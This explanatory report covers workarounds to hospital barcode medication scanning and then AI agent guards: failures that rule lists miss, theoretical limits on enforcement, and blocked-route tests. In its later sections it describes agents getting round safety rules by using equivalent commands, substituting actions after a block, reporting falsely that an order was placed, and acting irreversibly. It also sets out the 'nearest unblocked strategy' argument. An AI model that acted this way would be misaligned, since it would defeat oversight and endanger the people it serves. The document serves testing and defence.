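Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. One was a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest, and the other four belonged to one East Coast group with 929 beds. The researchers made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff and managers, and attended meetings about the scanners. They also took part in a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process and lists the ways each step could go wrong, and read one month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals.

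The researchers found 15 workarounds and sorted them into three groups. Seven leave out a step, one puts steps in the wrong order, and seven change a step or add an unauthorized one. The last column of the table shows whether they listed the override logs among their sources for each workaround.

| Group | Workaround | Possible error | In the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left out | Scanning a drug without reading its label or the drug list | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
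| Step left out | Doctors not reviewing the electronic drug record | Unneeded or wrong drug | No |
| Step left out | Not reading the special instructions for a drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | No |
| Step left out | Skipping a second nurse's check, or confirming it without looking | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| Step left out | Not checking for new orders | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
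| Step left out | Not scanning the patient | Wrong patient | Yes |
| Step left out | Not scanning the drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | Yes |
| Wrong order | Recording a dose before the patient has taken it | Missed dose | No |
| Unauthorized step | Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode | Wrong patient | No |
| Unauthorized step | Preparing several patients' drugs together | Wrong patient | No |
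| Unauthorized step | Scanning a label that is no longer on the drug | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| Unauthorized step | Scanning one packet several times | Wrong drug or dose | No |
| Unauthorized step | Leaving the cart, and its warning screen, outside the room | Wrong patient | No |
| Unauthorized step | Giving part of a dose but recording all of it | Wrong dose given or recorded | Yes |
| Unauthorized step | Muting the alarm | Any of these | No |

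The researchers found 31 probable causes for the 15 workarounds. For example, on some packets, a sticker reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered it. Twelve of the causes were organizational, such as drugs that arrived without barcodes or too few nurses on a shift. Eleven were technological, including failing batteries, carts too bulky for patients' rooms, and warning beeps that sounded like confirmation beeps. Three were related to the task, two to the patient, and three to the surroundings, such as a noisy corridor or a room without a wireless signal.

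A hospital can rarely get rid of a workaround by fixing one cause. One workaround, leaving a drug unscanned, had 19 possible causes. Slow or difficult scanning contributed to 14 of the 15 workarounds.

According to the logs, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the software in December 2005 for 31,772 of 307,698 doses (10.3%) and 6,035 of 142,203 patient identifications (4.2%). In each override, the nurse went ahead without a matching scan and recorded a reason. Sometimes the nurse ignored a mismatch, but far more often, it seems, the barcode would not scan. For about three quarters of the drug overrides, nurses recorded only that scanning had failed, not whether the label or the scanner was at fault. For 60% of the patient overrides, the patient had no readable wristband.

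Little of this friction led to a caught error. The hospitals logged almost 38,000 overrides in that month. In a later year, mismatch warnings changed what nurses did about 2,000 times a month, which makes a rough ratio of 19 overrides for every warning that worked. Nurses who struggle with that many failed scans have little reason to suspect that the next failure means they are holding the wrong drug.

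### From a torn label to a wrong dose

Suppose a patient needs 200 mg of a drug, and the pharmacy sends four 50 mg tablets in separate packets. One label is torn and won't scan. The nurse could ask the pharmacy for a replacement, but the patient would have to wait. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses instead scanned one good packet several times. The software would record four correct tablets, although it had checked only one. If the torn packet held a similar-looking tablet of another strength, the patient would get the wrong dose and the log wouldn't show the error.

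Another workaround for a bad label defeats the check completely. *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The nurse had a drug with a smudged label, so she or he copied the drug's label from the ordering system and pasted it in. The software was then comparing the order with a copy of itself, and the two would have matched whatever drug the nurse was holding. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why the matching code also has to come from the drug the patient is about to receive.

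A wrong tablet that gets past scanning in this way is a covered failure that the check missed, not displacement, because barcode scanning is meant to catch wrong tablets. A hospital that counted it as an uncovered failure would wrongly conclude that its list of checks was too short, when the fault was that nobody had carried out the check.

### The patient who is asleep

A nurse can give a drug through a drip without waking the patient, but scanning a wristband that is under the blankets may wake them. Patterson and colleagues found that most nurses in the VA hospitals tried not to disturb sleeping patients, particularly when none of the drugs due had to be swallowed. Nurses could type in a patient's number instead of scanning the wristband, and every nurse observed using the software did so at least once. Some scanned a wristband stapled into the paper chart next to the patient's photograph,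 or one lying on a table beside the patient.

Typing a patient's number is dangerous because it opens the record of the patient the nurse has in mind, even if someone else is in the bed. In the Norwegian hospital, Mulac and colleagues found three patients who had changed rooms while their drug drawers still carried the old room number. If a nurse took one of these drawers to the old room and typed the number of the patient it belonged to, every drug would match the record but go to the wrong person. Scanning the wristband of the patient in the bed would reveal the mistake.

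Override logs may undercount how often nurses skipped the wristband for reasons such as the patient being asleep, in the shower or too agitated to scan. In Koppel's hospitals, only 98 of the 6,035 patient overrides gave a reason of this kind. The behaviour may have been rare, but it could also have been common without appearing in the logs, because a nurse who scans a spare copy of the barcode doesn't need an override.

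### Do workarounds go with more errors?

Koppel and colleagues listed errors that workarounds could cause, but did not measure whether they caused any. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) looked for a link between the two in Dutch hospitals. Observers watched nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients and recorded workarounds and errors. Nurses used workarounds for 66% of the doses. (A later paper on the same data, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, reports 62.7%.) The most common workaround was not scanning at all (36%), followed by not scanning a patient who wore no wristband (28%).

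After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Odds are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without one, so this does not mean that errors were three times as common. If 10% of doses given without a workaround had an error, this ratio would imply errors in about 25% of doses given with one.

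The link is strong and the sample is large, but the study can't show that the workarounds caused the errors. A rushed nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake. The later paper found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning, which gives some reason to suspect this. Researchers can adjust for the time of day, but not for everything else that might make both workarounds and errors more likely.

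The kind of error matters even more, because 78% of the errors that van der Veen and colleagues recorded were omissions, in which the patient did not get a drug that was due. Failing to scan a drug seems unlikely to make a nurse forget to give it, whereas forgetting a dose would explain why it was not scanned. If the observers counted some forgotten doses as unscanned ones, part of the association would be true by definition. Skipping a scan could more plausibly lead a nurse to give a wrong dose or a drug that nobody had ordered, but these made up only 14% of the errors. An odds ratio for those errors alone would be a better guide to the effect of skipping a scan.

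### Side effects when nurses do scan

Even nurses who scan correctly have to fit their work around the software. Patterson and colleagues watched seven nurses at one VA hospital for 21 hours before the switch to scanning, and 26 nurses at three VA hospitals for 60 hours after it. They analysed 67 episodes and identified five side effects that could lead to harm. One was that nurses took shortcuts when busy, such as typing in patient numbers instead of scanning them.

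The software also removed some drugs from the list by itself. One patient's chemotherapy was late because there was nowhere to attach the drip, and another patient missed a sedative while away from the ward for several hours. Both drugs disappeared from the screen some hours after they were due. The nurses noticed and gave them anyway, but a nurse who trusted the list could have missed the dose, which would have been a guard-created failure.

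Doctors and nurses also saw less of each other's work. With paper records, doctors could check at the bedside which drugs a patient had received. After the switch, all seven junior doctors in a focus group said they did not routinely look at a patient's orders in the barcode software because it took too long. They estimated that they had done so about three times a week with paper records at another hospital. Each of those reviews had been a chance to notice a wrong order, an error that scanning can't catch.

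Barcode scanning made unusual orders harder to handle. Doctors used to order a gradual reduction in a steroid dose by describing the schedule in a note, which one pharmacist estimated took less than a minute to approve. But the scanner needed a separate order for each day's dose. The researchers watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes replacing one such order with 14 new ones.

The fifth side effect was pressure to give drugs on time. Nurses had to type an explanation for late doses, and several worried that managers could now easily compare their punctuality. One nurse thought colleagues would put off other work to give drugs on time. Before the switch to barcode scanning, the researchers had seen a nurse interrupt a drug round to fix the restraints of a patient at risk of falling. If nurses became less willing to do that, the drug record might improve while more patients fell, and a count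 of medication errors would not include those falls.

This evidence shows how harm could happen but not how often it did. One person made all the observations, was looking for negative effects, and did not collect data on medication errors. The software was an early version, and Patterson and colleagues thought better design, policy and training could reduce all five side effects.

### When a workaround protects the patient

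The same researchers describe a workaround that probably helped a patient. A patient with continuing chest pain arrived on a short-staffed VA ward, and a doctor ordered two drugs for immediate use. The nurse expected the orders but could not find them in the barcode software, which did not display a drug until a pharmacist had approved it. The nurse found the orders waiting in the ordering system, borrowed the more urgent drug from another patient's drawer and gave it straight away.

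The workaround may have been the right decision, because following the procedure would have left a heart patient untreated for longer, but it also created risks. The nurse gave the drug without the pharmacist's approval, which exists partly to catch allergies and dangerous interactions. The software would not accept a record of a drug it did not display, so the nurse entered the dose several hours later and the record showed the wrong time. A nurse on the next shift might then have delayed the following dose, or a doctor might have misjudged how well the drug was working.

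Other workarounds keep the check intact. Lichtner and Dowding give the example of a wristband that is no longer on the patient. The nurse can ask who the patient is and confirm that the details on the band match before scanning it. This breaks the rule but still does what the rule is for. Lichtner and Dowding suggest judging a workaround by whether it removes one of the checks, not by whether it departs from the written procedure. Some VA nurses gave up some of the protection of one check to strengthen another by preparing drugs away from the patient. Patients tended to interrupt with questions and requests, and the nurses wanted to concentrate on spotting wrong orders.

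*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) calls the tension of using workarounds to be a "good nurse" inevitable. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and concluded that repeating the rules or adding more might not reduce workarounds. The Norwegian figures support this view. Nurses left 259 of 884 drugs unscanned, but 196 had no barcode, so at most 63 of the unscanned drugs, about a quarter, could have been scanned. Some barcodes were missing because nurses on an earlier shift had not attached them, but those nurses had to label the drugs by hand, which the researchers described as challenging to do without workarounds.

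Working conditions don't fully explain why nurses skipped scanning. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (Grailey, Hussain and Wylleman, 2023) compared hospital wards where nurses scanned often with wards where they rarely did. Nurses on both described the same obstacles, which suggests that team culture also matters. One Norwegian nurse did not use the scanner during an entire drug round.

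A hospital still has good reason to check whether the rule fits the work before it blames the nurse. Retraining nurses doesn't fix a label that won't scan or a cart that won't fit through the door. One of the hospital groups that Koppel and colleagues studied had so many problems with failing batteries that it replaced the batteries in every machine. Disciplining nurses instead might have taught them to hide the problem, for example by scanning a spare barcode, which looks better in the log than an honest override.

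### What the logs leave out

A hospital that relied on its override logs would miss most of the workarounds. Just three of the 15 appeared in those logs, whereas direct observation contributed evidence on 13, as the last column of the table shows. Only observation revealed that some nurses left the cart in the corridor, where they could not see its warning that the drug was for another patient. The software recorded the scan and displayed the warning, but the log could not show that the nurse was unable to see it.

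The Norwegian system provided neither override records nor scanning rates, so the researchers had to count scans by watching nurses. The Dutch observers found workarounds in about two thirds of administrations, compared with overrides for 10.3% of doses in the American logs. The hospitals, software and definitions all differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from observing nurses rather than reading logs. Finding out would require doing both for the same doses.

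Some of the Norwegian nurses said they were scanning because someone was watching them, so the true scanning rates were probably lower than the recorded 71% of drugs and 80% of wristbands. The Dutch team used disguised observation, in which observers conceal what they are looking for. The choice of shift can also bias the results, because a study of only the morning round would have missed the evenings, when workarounds were most common.

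Observation is also slow. Mulac and colleagues needed more than 32 hours to observe 884 drugs, while the American logs covered over 300,000 doses in a month. Koppel and colleagues used both methods. They searched the logs for frequent or puzzling overrides, then went to the wards to watch what nurses did and ask them why.

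## Finding the failures a rule list does not cover

Software can record every tool call an AI agent makes, so testers don't have to watch it work. But the record doesn't show which calls were mistakes, and a guard's rules flag only the mistakes someone anticipated. To find the others, testers need a list of failures that doesn't come from the rules.

### Collect failures before writing rules

Testers can build a list of failures by running the agent without the guard and checking the result of each task, or by collecting mistakes from past use. *AgentGuard* drew its rules from 461 documented failures of coding agents on 282 tasks and set aside the failures on another 100 tasks for testing.

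Testers who start from a guard's rules may measure only the failures those rules cover. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for three test agents: an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. To count violations without the guard, they ran the same rules without letting them block anything. An airline agent running on GPT-5 broke at least one rule in 20% of tasks. With the guard, the figure was necessarily zero, because the same rules blocked actions and defined violations. Recording without blocking is still a good way to learn how often a guard would step in.

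The next step is to sort the failures by the harm or loss that followed, because different commands can cause the same harm. Naik and colleagues sorted theirs by the mistake in the tool call, such as a wrong tool or a missing input. Their method helps a developer repair the agent, but it puts trivial and dangerous mistakes in the same group.

Testers then mark which failures each rule would catch. The table does this for six invented failures of the medication agent.

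| Outcome | What the agent does | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | Orders ten times the usual dose | Stops it (maximum-dose rule) |
| Overdose | Orders one drug under two brand names | Misses it, because the duplicate rule compares names |
| Overdose | Orders a permitted dose too many times a day | Has no rule for it |
| Allergic reaction | Orders a drug on the patient's allergy list | Stops it (allergy rule) |
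| Allergic reaction | Orders a drug when only a doctor's note mentions the allergy | Misses it, because the allergy rule reads only the list |
| Missed treatment | Never writes the order | Has no rule for it |

The guard stops two of the six failures. The rules cover two more, but the guard misses them. The hospital could fix those rules by having the guard compare ingredients and read the notes. No rule covers the last two, so fixing existing rules will not help with them.

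Software can do some of the marking by checking recorded tool calls against the rules. *LEANGUARD* did this for runs that had no guard and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed something. Raban and colleagues did something similar for hospitals when they re-entered old faulty orders to see whether newer software would offer a safeguard.

Finally, testers should check how well the guard stops failures that its rule writers did not foresee. Before anyone writes a rule, the testers pick some types of failure at random and hide them from the rule writers. Later they run the finished guard on the hidden failures and count how many it stops. *AgentGuard* held back tasks rather than types of failure, so a test task could contain the same type of failure as the tasks used to write the rules. Even hidden types are an easier test than real use, because testers can hide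 only types they have already found, and they tend to find the common ones first.

### Why a list leaves gaps

A rule that identifies actions by their form, such as the name of a command, can miss a harmful action when a different command has the same effect. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in a smart-home "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. The skill required the user's confirmation before the agent locked or unlocked a door. Its ordinary command for switching devices included this check, but a general-purpose command that could control the same lock did not. When a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, the agent used the general-purpose command and the door opened without confirmation.

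The researchers tested 402 skills that had explicit safety rules and could change something important. A language model wrote ordinary requests, an agent carried them out, and a program compared the recorded steps with the rules. In 120 skills (30%), at least one request led the agent to break a rule. This figure does not measure how often requests lead to a broken rule, and the researchers were searching hard for violations. Many of the rules were only instructions for the agent to read, so some violations occurred because the agent ignored or misread a rule, and an action guard would prevent these.

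Reading the rules more carefully would not have been enough to find the gaps, because in 46 of the 120 skills a separate language model had rated every rule as well written. Some rules depended on words nobody had defined. For example, one skill required confirmation before sending an email, but the agent treated details the user had supplied earlier as confirmation and sent an email after the user had refused. Other rules contradicted each other. A payment skill forbade collecting sensitive personal information, but its sign-up process required a name, email address and phone number.

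Some tools have too many possible effects to list. *LEANGUARD* stops calls whose effect it can't determine, such as some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). This stops harmful commands that the rules don't cover, but it also stops harmless ones.

Whether an action is harmful can also depend on what the agent did before it. Sending a file to an outside address may be fine unless the agent has just copied patient records into it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rule against this can work only while the agent is running, because the violation depends on the agent's earlier steps.

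Ray's test used 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, the user had requested one action, and the request for the other came from untrusted text returned by a tool. A check that looks only at the action can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized action as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 56%. Context therefore helps only if the guard can interpret it, which is one reason to consider replacing some rules with a model-based check.

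How much of a policy can rules cover? Hong and colleagues went through 126 requirements for their three agents and judged that rules could enforce 93 of them (74%). The share was lower for the medical-records agent, at 34 of 57 (60%). They found four kinds of requirement that rules could not enforce:

- how the agent should speak, such as staying neutral
- not making up information
- following a procedure in the right order
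- anything that needs common sense, such as deciding whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation

A language model wrote the medical requirements, so the share could differ at a real hospital. The team also left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules because writing them required medical knowledge it lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital could supply that knowledge, but until it does, the rule list does not cover those failures either.

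### What a guard can enforce in theory

In a July 2026 paper, Ray asks which policies a guard could enforce if it never misjudged a fact. To enforce a policy in Ray's sense, the guard must stop every violation and never block or change an action in a sequence that obeys the policy. It must also decide before each action takes effect, because it can't undo the action afterward.

Ray proves that a guard can enforce a policy only if two conditions hold. First, every violation must happen at a definite step, after which nothing can correct it. Second, the guard must be able to determine, from the actions so far and the proposed action, whether the proposed action is that step. A daily limit on transfers meets both conditions, because the guard can keep a running total and block the transfer that would exceed the limit.

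The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition because the guard must allow or block a payment before any confirmation could arrive. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed.

Omissions have the same problem. Suppose a policy requires the medication agent to eventually order the patient's usual blood thinner. The agent could always write the order at the next step, so it never definitely fails. A deadline would make the failure definite, but the guard would still have no action to block, so the hospital would need a separate check for missing orders.

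A designer can sometimes get around the limit by holding an action back. Ray notes that a system could enforce the payment policy by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. The medication agent's orders already wait for a signature, so the hospital could hold an order for a risky drug until the agent has also ordered the accompanying blood test. Another way around the limit is to change the policy. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing "do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" with a rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but the rule would deny compensation to a customer who asks for "my money back".

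Ray proves that if a rule language is rich enough, no program can always work out whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. Simpler languages avoid this problem and can still express spending limits, quotas and bans that start when a user withdraws permission. A hospital that wants software to find rules in its guard that can never block anything should therefore choose a simpler language.

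### The cost in usefulness

Many policies require a judgement, such as whether an email contains private information, and the guard will sometimes get it wrong. A guard that blocks more readily misses fewer violations but also blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that, given the information a guard has, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of missed violations. No rule or combination of rules can achieve a lower rate without new information.

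In practice, meeting a target miss rate can mean blocking most harmless instructions. Ray had 23 models judge 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each model's blocking threshold to meet a target miss rate. With a target of 10%, one model, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a target of 5%, the procedure blocked every instruction for all 23 models. The small sample explains much of this. Each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 harmful examples, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate without blocking everything. A hospital that wants a low certified miss rate therefore needs many examples of real violations as well as a good judge.

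When Ray put guards on a working agent, the strict one greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. A more lenient one blocked only 12% of calls and barely changed task completion (24.3%, against 25.4% with no guard). But attacks still succeeded in 30 of 949 runs, compared with 45 without a guard, a drop that could be due to chance. Precise rules for a narrow job can reduce task completion much less than the strict guard did. In one set of tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without *LEANGUARD* and 70.9% with it when the guard explained its blocks, a difference that could also be due to chance.

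### Six weeks of adding checks

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes in unusual detail what happens when someone keeps adding rules after each failure. The study covers Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own repository, a folder of text files and scripts with a full history of changes, used for job applications, language study and deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited it daily from 4 September to 15 October 2026. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, the owner was to add a written rule or an automatic check and log the reason. One guard inspected each shell command and blocked destructive ones. Another ran 17 checks before it let an agent save a set of changes to the history.

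Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found 118 failures in the history, logs, audit reports and a diary. The largest group was 48 cases of stale documentation, statements that became wrong when something else in the repository changed. In another 20, an agent stated a wrong fact, and six were destructive or risky actions. After the fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 of the 118 cases and did not recur for at least a week in eight. For the other 71, too little time had passed or the records were not enough to tell.

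Stale documentation kept coming back in new forms. On 24 September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. Then the stated numbers of scripts and skills went out of date, and new checks on 3 October dealt with those. Next, documents mentioned scripts that no longer existed, which led to a fix on 9 October. Each check removed the narrow pattern it was written for, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. On 14 October, two full audits by language models found 38 more stale statements.

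The fixes also caused problems. The command guard searched for forbidden text, so it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and the same error recurred weeks later. A timer that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added to stop agents from editing out-of-date copies caused a more serious problem. Every few minutes it fetched the latest version, even while an agent was working. It set aside and restored unsaved edits 197 times, and some of these operations caused file conflicts during sessions. The conflicts continued until 14 October, when a new check paused the timer during agent sessions.

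The guards also missed some failures that their rules were meant to cover. The command guard recognized one destructive command in its usual form but not in an equivalent form. In another case, an agent removed a piece of personal information from a file and then wrote it into the log entry about the removal, which the scanner for private data did not check. Still, in 74 recorded sessions, the command guard blocked all four attempts to overwrite the shared history and 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders. The counts don't show whether the other six were harmful.

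The main rule file nearly quadrupled in two weeks, to 3,543 words, before Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped its length. The file then shrank, but rules moved into other files. The rule text as a whole grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 over the six weeks, despite a manual cut of about a third.

The study also tested how well an audit finds failures that no check covers. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took a copy of the repository with 47 known stale statements, planted 20 more errors and had three models audit it three times each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found 50% of the real stale statements in an average run but 80% of the planted errors, so testers who measure an audit only with planted errors are likely to overrate it. All nine audits missed the same 12 real stale statements. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so the owner would waste little time on false ones.

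### Replaying five old failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether the fixes for five past failures still mattered. Sonnet 5.5 tried each original task three times in a copy of the repository from just before the fix, and three times in the same copy with only the fix added. The table gives the number of runs in which the failure occurred.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
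|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the stated number of skills out of date | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a newer entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command | Command guard | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

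When the fixes were removed, only the first failure recurred. With the check in place, the software rejected the agent's first attempt and listed which numbers were wrong, and the agent corrected them. In a third run, the agent declined the task because another rule required it to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The same rule stopped all six runs of the last task. The agents had read the real date, which made old deadlines look urgent, so the replay setup was partly responsible for this lost work.

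The other fixes may still be useful despite the zeros. Both copies had a written ban on the dash, so the replay tested only the automatic check. No agent tried the destructive command, so the guard had nothing to block. Only the reversed decision tested what happens when a written rule is missing. Older models gave some evidence that automatic checks work better than written rules. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a forbidden dash and the check caught it, whereas Sonnet 4.5 overestimated the time in two of three runs with the written rule and two of three without it.

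With only three runs per condition, a failure that happens half the time would be missed one time in eight. Even the clearest result, three of three runs against none of two, would arise by chance one time in ten if the check did nothing. But all 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a developer could do many more.

The study has other limits. One person owned the repository, wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and settled disagreements over how to classify them. The audits on 14 October also account for 35 of the 48 cases of stale documentation. Without that day, stale documentation makes up 13 of 83 failures, or 16%, instead of 41%. It may appear to be the dominant problem only because somebody searched for it most thoroughly.

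The new forms of stale documentation may not be displacement either. A check on the number of skills doesn't make anyone retire a script, and documents that mentioned the script would have gone out of date anyway. The owner may have noticed the next problem once the previous one was fixed. It would be displacement if the check made agents more careless about everything else, for example because they corrected only the lines it listed. The replay could have tested this by counting every other stale statement in both copies, but it counted only the failure that the fix was for. The timer, by contrast, did cause the file conflicts.

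### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Even a careful search will miss some types of failure, but testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often these will turn up. As *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes it, the estimated chance that the next item is of an unseen type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of items in the sample.

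Suppose testers collect 200 failures of the medication agent and sort them into types, and 14 of the types appear only once. Then an estimated 14/200, or 7%, of the next failures will be of types nobody has seen.

This works because the next failure should be of a new type about as often as a failure picked at random from the sample is of a type not found in the rest. Of the 200 failures, 14 are of a type that does not appear among the other 199, so the next failure should be of a new type about 7% of the time.

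The 7% is an estimate, and with so few single sightings the true figure could easily be 4% or 10%. It depends on how finely the testers divide the types. If they count a wrong dose of each drug as a separate type, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The rule list also does not cover failures of any type that testers have seen but have not written a rule for, and the 7% leaves these out.

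The estimate can be useful even when testing finds no failures. Testers can sort all of the program's behaviour into types. A first failure would be a new type, so the chance of seeing a new type is an upper limit on the chance of a failure, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains.

Developers are likely to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it looks low enough, so a lucky streak could end the testing too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than 10% of future sessions would produce an unseen type of failure. For a hospital, 10% would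 still be far too high. The method also ignores severity, so an unseen failure that kills a patient counts the same as one that misspells a name.

### Why a guard breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every failure, including the next one, is an independent draw from the same mix of types. Failures in one repository on one day are not independent, so the 35 cases from Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audit day would be a poor basis for it. Testers also break the assumption if they find one failure and then look for others like it. *STADS* (2018), which applies the estimate to software testing, examines a similar bias in tools that choose their next test based on earlier results.

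Adding a guard changes the mix of failures. The failures it covers become rarer, substitution and the exposure effect can make other types more common, and the guard introduces new ones. An estimate from runs without the guard therefore applies only to the agent without the guard.

The procedure that Li, Hays and colleagues propose doesn't remove this problem. It lets developers define an unseen failure as one that their existing fixes would not prevent, which is close to the definition of an uncovered failure. But its guarantee holds only if the agent's behaviour stays the same throughout the test, which may not be true if developers install each fix as they go.

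To get a valid estimate for the guarded agent, testers can switch the guard on, keep its rules fixed and collect a new sample of failures from independent tasks. If they change a rule, they should start the count again. They should also report the result per task as well as per failure. Suppose the 200 failures without the guard came from 2,000 tasks, and another 2,000 tasks with the guard produce 100 failures, with 12 types seen once. The estimated chance that a task produces an unseen type of failure falls from 0.7% (14 in 2,000) to 0.6% (12 in 2,000), even though the estimated share of failures that are of an unseen type rises from 7% to 12%. The share rises only because total failures fell by half, while the number of types seen once fell only from 14 to 12.

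## Testing what an agent does after it is blocked

Testers can block an agent on purpose and record what it does next. A change in the mix of failures doesn't show how the agent responded when the guard stopped it.

### A blocked-route test

Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and blocks the usual way of doing it. Some versions of the task leave a safe alternative and others leave none, because the right response differs between the two.

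Suppose a doctor asks the medication agent to treat a chest infection according to the ward's protocol. The agent orders the protocol's first choice, a penicillin, and the guard blocks the order because the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy. In one version of the task, the protocol also lists a second-choice antibiotic that suits the patient. In the other, testers delete that line, so the agent has no safe order to write.

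| Response | Example | If there is a second choice | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the safe route | Orders the second-choice antibiotic | Correct | Not possible |
| Asking | Asks the doctor which drug to use | Safe but slower | Correct |
| Stopping | Reports that it ordered nothing, and why | Lost work | Correct |
| Retrying | Proposes the same penicillin again | Wasted time | Wasted time |
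| Substitution | Orders another penicillin that the rule doesn't recognize | Harmful | Harmful |
| False reporting | Tells the doctor that the antibiotic is on order | Harmful | Harmful |

Proposing the same order again can be the safe response to a block, for example when the guard blocked the order because the patient's weight was missing and the agent looks up the weight before resubmitting.

One run can include several of these responses. The agent might repeat the blocked order, order a different penicillin, and then tell the doctor that it followed the protocol. Testers therefore need to record every step after the block and compare the agent's final message with the orders it placed. In this example, the substitution would appear only in the tool calls, and testers would need both the calls and the message to see that the report was false.

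*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test whether agents hold back when they should. It had 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contained a task the agent should carry out and a version it should not, changed in a single detail, such as a missing input or a failing tool. An agent passed a pair only if it acted on the first task and refused or asked a question on the second. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, therefore scores zero. One that acts at random with probability *p* passes *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

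When a task involved changing something, a program checked whether the agent had made the change and a language model judged its final message. Together, the checks caught agents that did something irreversible before reporting that they could not go ahead, such as cancelling a flight and then finding that the customer could not rebook. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. All 17 are older than today's leading models, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

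Testers can also save a run at the moment of the block and continue it many times from there. If the agent never substitutes in 60 continuations, its substitution rate at that point is probably below 5%, because an agent with a 5% rate would go 60 continuations without substituting only about one time in 20. That result applies to one moment in one task, so testers also need to run many different tasks.

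Some agents will read the allergy list and never propose the penicillin. Testers should count those runs separately, because they don't show how the agent responds to a block.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a theoretical reason to expect substitution. In its example, an AI has the goal of making people happy and, as it becomes more capable, starts planning to give them heroin. When the programmers add a large penalty for giving heroin, the AI switches to giving cocaine. When they penalize all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalize giving people any drug by force, it eventually considers paying humans to do it.

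An AI chooses action X because X scores highest on its goal. Its programmers add a penalty P to exclude X and similar bad actions. The AI then chooses X′, the action most like X that doesn't trigger P, because whatever made X score well probably makes X′ score well too. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes able to consider more actions.

Yudkowsky expects this problem under three conditions:

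- The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that can lead it from X to a similar action.
- The possible actions are too many and too varied for anyone to describe everything similar to X. This isn't true of tic-tac-toe, where a programmer can check every square.
- The AI has no exact definition of what people want. A chess program does have an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep adding penalties to tell it which positions are good.

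Unlike a penalty, a guard removes an action without changing the agent's goal, but the argument still applies. Suppose the medication agent ranks its options by how likely each is to complete the task. If a guard blocks its first choice, a penicillin, the agent moves to its second, which could be substituting another penicillin or asking the doctor. A blocked-route test shows which of these the agent does.

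The second condition depends on the agent's tools. Testers can check every alternative if an agent can only choose from twelve approved drugs, but not if it can run any shell command. Yudkowsky's remedy is to let an AI act only within approved categories, which is similar to a guard's list of permitted actions.

In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic argument but doubted that sensible developers would build an AI that maximizes a goal subject to a list of exceptions. Yudkowsky suspected that other designs would also end up maximizing something over a wide range of options. It is unclear how far today's language models maximize anything, but developers impose lists of prohibitions on agents that keep trying until a task is done. This is close enough to the first condition to make testing worthwhile.

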